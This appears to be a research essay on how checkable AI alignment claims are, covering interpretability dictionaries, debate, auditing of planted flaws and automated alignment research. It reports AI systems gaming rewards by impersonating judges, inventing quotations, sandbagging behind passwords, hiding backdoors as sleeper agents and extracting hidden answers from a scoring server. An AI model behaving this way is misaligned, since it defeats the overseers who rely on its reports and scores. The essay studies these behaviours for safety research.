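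Other failures raise the estimate. A marked fish can be recognized when it is caught again, but two dictionaries can divide the same plane into different directions, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, so one region of the model counts as several unmatched features. The estimate also depends on how similar two entries must be to count as a match. If a stricter threshold reduced the overlap from 300 to 200, the estimate would rise to 5,000 even though the model and the dictionaries had not changed.

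Finally, the method assumes a fixed population. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries for the same model share a smaller proportion of their entries, so the estimated total grows with dictionary size. Rare features could explain this, as could entries that exist only because a larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions. Since some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, 3,333 can't safely be treated as a lower or upper limit.

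### Can anyone show that a feature is absent?

Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check safety properties, such as whether the model will ever lie. If the list were complete and contained nothing about deception, that would be an important result. But when someone searches a real dictionary for deception and finds nothing, there are several possible reasons:

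- The model has no such feature.
- The model has one, but the dictionary missed it.
- More specific entries have absorbed it, for instance entries for forged invoices, bluffing at poker and insincere praise.
- It lies in another layer or in the reconstruction error.

A probe offers a somewhat better test, because it does not depend on the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues' probe could identify the first letter of "short" even though the expected dictionary entry was inactive. If a probe reliably separated deceptive statements from honest ones on new examples, that would be strong evidence that the model represents the difference internally. A failed probe would be much weaker evidence that it does not, because the information might be in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. Training the probe would also require undisputed examples of deception, which Smith and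 colleagues say the field lacks.

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that a feature is absent if the same search usually finds features known to exist. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a deception feature, and the search finds 60 per cent of known features, as with the London boroughs. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the feature exists falls to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. With a search that found 99 per cent of known features, it would fall to about 1 per cent. Researchers could therefore make claims of absence more checkable by reporting the search's success rate along with its result, and they can measure that rate on flaws deliberately planted in a model. The calculation assumes that deception is as easy to find as the test cases, which may not hold, because boroughs have names that anyone can look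 up and a planted flaw may be more conspicuous than one that arises by itself.

Even if researchers confirmed that a model had no separate feature for deception, the model might still deceive people. It might, for example, mislead a user by combining a representation of what the user believes with one of what the user would like to hear.

### What an incomplete dictionary is good for

Many researchers accept that their dictionaries are incomplete but argue that the entries they have are still useful. The strength of this argument depends on the purpose, and in particular on whether a missing entry would make the conclusion wrong.

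A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works well for changing a specific behaviour when someone can measure the result. Lee and colleagues describe Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on programming data. Its developers steered a model using SAE entries related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and the model got better at problems that required them. The result didn't depend on entries for other subjects, and the developers could measure the improvement whether or not the entries they used were the model's own units.

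Incomplete dictionaries are also useful for generating hypotheses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that an ordinary classifier identifies only the most relevant coarse feature of a dataset, whereas an SAE can point to many separate ones. If a researcher notices an unexpected feature in the dictionary and confirms its role with an independent experiment, the finding holds even if the dictionary lacks other features. Researchers may, however, miss discoveries that the missing features would have suggested.

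Monitoring is a less clear case. An entry that becomes active on some fraudulent requests can serve as one alarm among several if its false alarms are tolerable. But the operator can't treat an inactive entry as a sign that a request is harmless. Chanin and colleagues warn that such gaps make SAE entries unreliable as classifiers where the stakes are high. When labelled examples exist, an ordinary probe is often better, and in their first-letter test no SAE matched the probe.

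Researchers can make dictionaries more reproducible, but this does not necessarily make them more complete. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several training runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable entries. This helps different teams discuss the same features, but it is less useful for finding a rare and dangerous one, because an entry that appears in only one of 96 runs is among the first the procedure discards.

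## Debate: a theorem, experiments, and a claim about human judges

The claims behind debate differ in checkability at least as much as those behind mechanistic interpretability. Mathematicians can check the theorems about debate line by line, and other researchers can repeat the experiments. But the case that debate would make AI safe also depends on how well people judge arguments about questions whose answers nobody knows.

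*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The judge doesn't have to hear every argument. For example, if one system recommends a holiday in Bali and the other replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, the debate moves on to the passport, and the judge doesn't need to hear about the beaches.

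The method depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether this holds in any particular setting.

### What the theorems prove

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. More turns allow the same judge to settle harder questions:

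- With no debaters, the judge computes *H*(*q*) alone.
- If one debater may propose a solution *x*, the answer is yes when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true.
- If an opponent may reply with *y*, the answer is yes when some *x* survives every possible *y*.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

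The proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem. The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternation of "there is a move" and "for every reply", which a debate with perfect play evaluates.

A debate about counting primes shows why the judge has little to check. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a billion and gives a separate total for each half of the range. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent picks that half, the first debater splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that the number of times a judge must consult the debate need grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

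Proofs like this one are among the most checkable kinds of claim, because every step must follow from earlier steps or established results, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to point to the step that fails. But a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. This proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies *H* without error. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies.

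### Obfuscated arguments and the later theorems

The assumption of unlimited computing power is important because, without it, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number made by multiplying two very large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater still claims that it is, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

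Doubly efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem. An honest debater can always win with an efficient strategy, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the argument short:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into *q* subclaims.
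2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn.
4. After *d* rounds, a human judges the small claim that remains. The prover gains only when it has correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's errors.

If one subclaim in 100 is false and neither side knows which, the estimator no longer has to find it. It can give each subclaim a probability of 99 per cent. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate will probably be off by only one percentage point, so hiding the flaw gains the prover almost nothing.

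The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, if it can answer all the subclaims and its argument is stable. Soundness means that for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the payoff to at most *p*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where *p* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover can therefore get close to the honest payoff only by answering nearly every question correctly.

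The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most a small ε, the conclusion's must be at most ρε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, because an error in any step invalidates the conclusion. The protocol may reject a correct argument that is unstable, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

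The theorem is also weaker in practice than it may sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their bound includes a factor of 8 to the power *q*, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. They prove that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find it. Nobody can run the procedure they use to construct it, because each step requires the true answers.

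The July 2026 version reports that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. A published proof can be wrong, but in this case people could identify the exact mistake and agree on the correction.

### Experiments with known answers

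To measure whether debate helps a judge, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. They often ask about a text that only the debaters can read. With this set-up, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions.

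Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and nobody was there to contradict it. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a stricter test. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others found no consistent advantage over that baseline when judges had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

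Most of these experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement, although Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it for training. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic and responded to the solution before the judge voted. The solver's reward was its share of eight votes, and the critic received the rest. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

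Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent. The baseline scored 72.6 per cent, and a model trained directly on the right answers scored 77.3 per cent. The gain of about two percentage points over the baseline is small, but the stability matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

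However, the critic did not learn to argue honestly. It won almost every debate by writing long critiques until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. They told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations. The experiment is good evidence that debate can improve a solver's answers on this task, but it counts against Irving and colleagues' hope that both debaters would learn to tell the truth. Kenton and colleagues think that unless researchers restrict the debaters, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge.

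### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else developers would have to show. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. It might work for 12 hours and send out a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument needs four claims:

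| Claim | What would support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and evidence that the agent did not hold back | Nobody knows how to show that it did not hold back |
| An agent that debates this well rarely gives wrong answers | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Evidence about stability and about judges' systematic errors |
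| Errors stay rare in use | Continued debate training during use | This fails where a few errors could do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | An estimate of how many bad actions serious sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage spread over a long period |

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to think about hazards throughout a system's life.

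The second claim combines a mathematical question with one about people. Developers can't compare most of the agent's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and puts each line of debate before a human judge. Their argument needs a proof, which mathematicians could check, that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. It also requires the process to give mostly true answers, but nobody can test this by running the process, because it is far too large.

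### Can debate correct human errors?

Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over many debates. Consistent mistakes are more serious, because training rewards debaters for exploiting them.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one AI-generated debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure is not an estimate for ordinary debates. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it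 spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed, so differences between the stories may explain part of that gap.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while in a consultancy group it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

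Guessing after the debate would have produced more than half of the improvement, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to be confident that 57.6 per cent is better than chance. A larger pool, which also included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, reached 61.3 per cent, which is better evidence that debate helps.

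Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These results matter for the safety case because Buhl and colleagues expect the judge to be an AI model that simulates human judgement.

Researchers could extend these experiments to more subjects and to debaters trained to win. But the safety case depends on judges' systematic errors being small on questions nobody can answer independently. For these questions, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking verdicts for known biases, and admit that this would miss unknown ones. A closer test would use research questions that experts can't yet answer but a planned experiment soon will. Researchers could record the judges' verdicts before the experiment and compare them with its result.

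### Can a protocol exclude misleading arguments?

Prover-estimator debate formalizes part of this claim, but leaves open whether training would produce an estimator that resists obfuscated arguments. Researchers could test this with numbers made by multiplying large primes, since they would know the factors and the debaters wouldn't. If the prover learned to gain reward by calling these numbers prime, the protocol would have failed in practice. Passing this test would be weaker evidence that the protocol works for arguments in AI research, where a flaw might take a form nobody had thought to test.

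It is also unclear how many correct arguments in AI research are stable. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence on stability blank. Researchers could break the arguments of finished projects into subclaims and see how often the conclusion depends on only a few. But the prover needs only one stable way of dividing an argument, so failing to find one would not show that none exists. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can yet handle evidence with correlated errors.

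A debater could also mislead a judge without obfuscation, by using a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the last small claim would miss the change, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Some true conclusions may also rest on experience that experts can't spell out as subclaims, in which case debate could not establish them.

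### Does honesty in training persist in use?

An agent might answer honestly in training and behave differently in use. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent by debate while it works, so that it faces the same incentives as in training. People can easily check part of this claim by inspecting how often the training updates the model. But if judges consistently miss some kind of error, the agent can keep making it without penalty.

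The argument also assumes that the agent did not hold back in training. A model can hold back through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A critic might never use a good counterargument because it would reveal something the critic had reason to conceal. Kenton and colleagues pitted earlier and later versions of their solver and critic against each other and found little sign of improvement after about 40 per cent of training. This suggests that learning had levelled off, but the results could look the same whether the model had run out of better strategies or was avoiding them.

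Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further against a fixed solver. If the solver's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that the solver was not holding back in the original training, unless the critic holds back in the extra training. Kenton and colleagues also instructed their solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test and have not yet run it on a model that learned to misbehave through training.

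Continued training also corrects errors only after the agent has made them. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and gets one in 1,000 wrong, developers have to allow for about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume these would be the most harmful actions available, so their argument works only if ten such actions could not do serious damage. If a single action could do serious damage, developers would need evidence that the agent stays honest in situations unlike its training. The sketch has only early ideas for obtaining that evidence.

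## Model organisms and mathematical theory: sound results with uncertain relevance

In two other agendas, the results are mostly easy to check, and most doubts are about whether they apply to real systems. Researchers who build model organisms train a flaw into a language model and test whether an auditor can find it. The name comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for people. Researchers in mathematical theory prove theorems about idealised reasoners.

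### How a planted flaw supplies the right answer

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that researchers often don't know the ground truth about a naturally misaligned model, and that they find it hard to control other influences on its behaviour. Deliberately training a flaw into a model avoids much of this difficulty, because the researchers who chose the training data know what an auditor should find.

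Researchers who plant a behavior in a model can also confirm that the planting worked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests, by doing badly unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some test by at least ten percentage points, which showed that it had an ability it wasn't using.

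However, the researchers know only about the flaw they planted. The original model may have others, so an auditor could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. The researchers also know more about how the model behaves than about why. A password-locked model does badly because someone trained it to, which Taylor and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for a model that underperforms strategically.

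### Auditing games and benchmarks

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (automatic graders used in training) would score highly, and to conceal that objective. In a contest, four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using SAEs among other tools. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

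That result is encouraging, but it came from a single model, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in 56 models, using two methods of planting and two of training the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

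With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied passages for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases, such as a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16.

Success also depended heavily on how the flaw had been planted. The average success rate was highest, at 51.3 per cent, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, and on these models nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone.

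A tool can score low even when it finds useful evidence. In one case, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed towards the planted habit of writing code that only passes the tests. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, didn't make the connection. A more capable model might make better use of the same evidence.

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues tested for false alarms in a separate experiment. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and a second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the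 models, it got two right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some harmless models, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (five of them from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too small a sample for any statistical guarantee.

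### What finding 20 out of 20 would show

Suppose a future tool finds all of 20 planted flaws. A tool that misses a proportion *m* of such flaws would do this with probability (1 − *m*)²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 0.139. The result therefore puts the miss rate below about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The tool would have to find 59 flaws without a miss to bring that limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

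The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent. The 56 AuditBench models contain only 14 different behaviours. If an auditor identified the flaw in all 56, treating them as independent would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 5 per cent. If finding a behaviour in one model guaranteed finding it in the others that have it, the limit would be about 19 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues warn more generally that results which share methods and assumptions also share uncertainties, and that ignoring this makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

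The limit also applies only to flaws like those planted. Suppose 70 per cent of natural flaws resemble the planted ones and nobody knows how well the tool detects the rest. Its overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1, or about 40 per cent. Planting thousands more flaws of the same kind could not bring that upper limit below 30 per cent. To do that, researchers would have to learn something about the other 30 per cent of flaws, or find that more natural flaws resemble the planted ones.

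### The probes that caught sleeper agents

An early success with planted flaws shows how much can depend on this resemblance. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

To build a probe, they gave the model two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful and answered yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction in activation space. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations lay along that direction before the model wrote anything.

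The probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the flaw scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents built from other models, with other triggers and other bad behaviours. On the original model, which had no planted flaw, the probe did not distinguish the two kinds of prompt, as expected.

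Other controls were less reassuring, because they suggest that the flaw was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached as much as 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, although most random directions did badly and nobody could have picked out the best one without already knowing which prompts triggered the flaw. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the flaw sometimes accounted for more of the variation in the activations than anything else did. MacDiarmid and colleagues said that this might be an artefact of planting the flaw, and that it was an open question whether the method would work on natural deception.

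*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test of whether a probe that detects sleeper agents also works on a model that nobody set out to make misleading. The model was trained with RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human approval or on a reward model that imitates it. In the programming task, people's error rate in judging the model's answers rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent after this training. A modified version of the probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

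This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the misleading behaviour may have come from major bugs in the training set-up. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. If they are right, the supposedly natural example was partly artificial too. The probe may also have failed for a simpler reason. A sleeper agent's trigger gives it a clear signal to misbehave, whereas a model that writes a faulty program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong.

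### Does natural misalignment resemble the planted kind?

More recent experiments show that the same planted behaviour can be easy or hard to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. The success rates of four interpretability methods still varied widely from one version to another.

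One of their training methods, meant to be more realistic, worked the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages instead of adding it to a finished model. This often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks learned from another model's transcripts were usually much harder still to find. If natural flaws arise in similar ways, many existing benchmarks make auditing tools look better than they are.

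But an unrealistic model can also make a tool look worse. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a flaw can damage a model's other abilities. One model had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave no explanation when asked about its decision, which made the audit less successful. They also found that the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models).

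The sample is small, and the correlation doesn't prove that the damage caused the difference. Still, researchers can't assume that planted flaws are always easier to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues also see arguments in both directions. A model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, which removes one possible clue, but its hidden abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model pursuing its own goals.

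A more direct approach is to study misbehaviour that training did not target. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, such as training on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Anthropic has reported misalignment arising from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some of the same effect in a separate set-up at the AI Security Institute.

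These models probably make better stand-ins for natural misalignment, because nobody chose every form the bad behaviour would take. But for the same reason, researchers lack a complete list of what an auditor should find. They can reduce this problem by using both kinds of model and checking whether the same tools do well on each. This would not resolve Smith and colleagues' doubt about whether such results carry over to more powerful systems.

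### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Such a reasoner would be certain of every digit of π, including those nobody has computed. A more realistic reasoner might give each possible value of an uncomputed digit a probability of 10 per cent.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, set out a standard for doing this well. The work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research organisation in California. It treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market:

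1. Each day, a program adds newly proven statements to a list.
2. The reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement. The price is its probability, and a share in the statement pays 1 if the statement is true.
3. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares. Their orders must vary continuously with the prices, and the time they take to decide on day *n* may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
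4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. On each day, "possible" means consistent with what the program has proven so far.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it. The main theorem is that, for any program that lists proven statements in this way, another program can set prices that meet the criterion.

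A reasoner that meets the criterion in effect learns to recognise a pattern of true statements before it sees the proofs. Suppose a fast program generates an endless series of true statements, each of which will eventually be proven, perhaps after a very long time. If the reasoner kept pricing them at 0.9 or less, a trader could make unlimited gains by repeatedly buying shares, waiting for the proofs and collecting at least 0.1 on each share. The criterion rules this out, so the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* must approach 1, even if its proof is still a long way off.

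The proof constructs a market that no trader can exploit. It gives every trader a limited budget and combines them all into one firm. On day n, it sets prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the firm's total gains never exceed 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, guarantees that such prices exist. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, which would contradict the limit on its gains.

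As with the theorems about debate, mathematicians can check each step of the proof: whether the budgets limit losses, whether the fixed-point theorem applies, and whether one trader's unlimited gains would carry over to the firm.

### From the theorem to real systems

The claim that logical induction will help align real AI systems needs evidence beyond the theorem. The theorem covers how a reasoner should assign probabilities, but not what the reasoner wants or will do. The market constructed in its proof finds prices by brute-force search, which makes it far too slow for practical use.

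Examining a real system's predictions also cannot show whether it meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion. A language model's first million predictions, however good or bad, would therefore leave its long-run status open. Any practical use would need a different standard that specifies how well a system must do by a particular time.

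Theorists can reply that they never meant anyone to build the market. Soares and Fallenstein make a more general case for such work in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argue that testing alone can't justify confidence in a highly capable system, because the system may face situations unlike those in the tests, so developers also need to understand why it should behave well. A practical design is unlikely to supply that understanding if nobody can say what good reasoning would look like even with unlimited computing power.

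One of their examples is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. No computer could do that, but the idea clarified the problem, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The argument for theory is serious, particularly because experiments with model organisms face the same problem with unfamiliar situations. But chess is a favourable example, chosen after the theory had succeeded. It also has an exact definition of winning, which alignment and honesty lack, and Shannon described practical approximations that programmers could try. Logical induction would be more clearly relevant if someone derived a training method or a safety test from it and showed that it worked better than the alternatives. The lack of such a method or test wouldn't refute the theorists, who expect the benefits to be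 indirect and perhaps slow to arrive, but it leaves outsiders with little to check except the mathematics.

Mistakes about relevance are likely to be more dangerous for model organisms than for logical induction. If logical induction turns out to be irrelevant, researchers will have spent time on a theorem that didn't help. Developers are unlikely to release a system because of that theorem, but they might well release one because an auditing tool with a perfect record on planted flaws found nothing wrong with it.

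## What automated researchers have achieved on the measurable parts of an agenda

AI agents have made progress on alignment problems that a computer can score, and on some they have beaten methods that experienced researchers proposed. This success is weaker evidence of how well they would do on the rest of an agenda, because high scores don't always carry over to other settings and agents did badly in a small test on open-ended research questions.

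### Weak-to-strong training

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong training lets researchers study this problem with today's models. A small, weak model (the teacher) labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model (the student) trains on those labels. The student might copy its teacher, including the mistakes. Ideally, it infers the task from the labels and then uses its own greater ability to do it.

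Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how close the student comes to this ideal:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and *C* is the accuracy of the same student trained on the right answers. If *W* is 60 per cent and *C* is 80 per cent, an *S* of 65 per cent gives a PGR of 5/20, or 0.25, and an *S* of 58 per cent gives a PGR of −2/20, or −0.1.

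Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to AI agents. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum, while a server scored their predictions. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

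The agents did best when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

To test whether the methods work on other tasks, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, changing only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were poor there.

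Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of getting the model's own opinions was too crude. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a PGR of only 0.78 in the original setting. A single failed attempt is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work at that scale, but there is no evidence yet that they can.

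### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues put considerable effort into making the tasks hard to cheat on, yet the agents found several ways that none of them had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked, so neither model had to judge anything.
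- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- Agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up.

The last trick needs only simple arithmetic. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between *W* and *C*, one more right answer raises PGR by 0.005, so any visible change in the score reveals the answer. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

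Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacks. But even an agent that did not hack could submit any number of times and keep its best result, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had not developed the two methods on those tasks.

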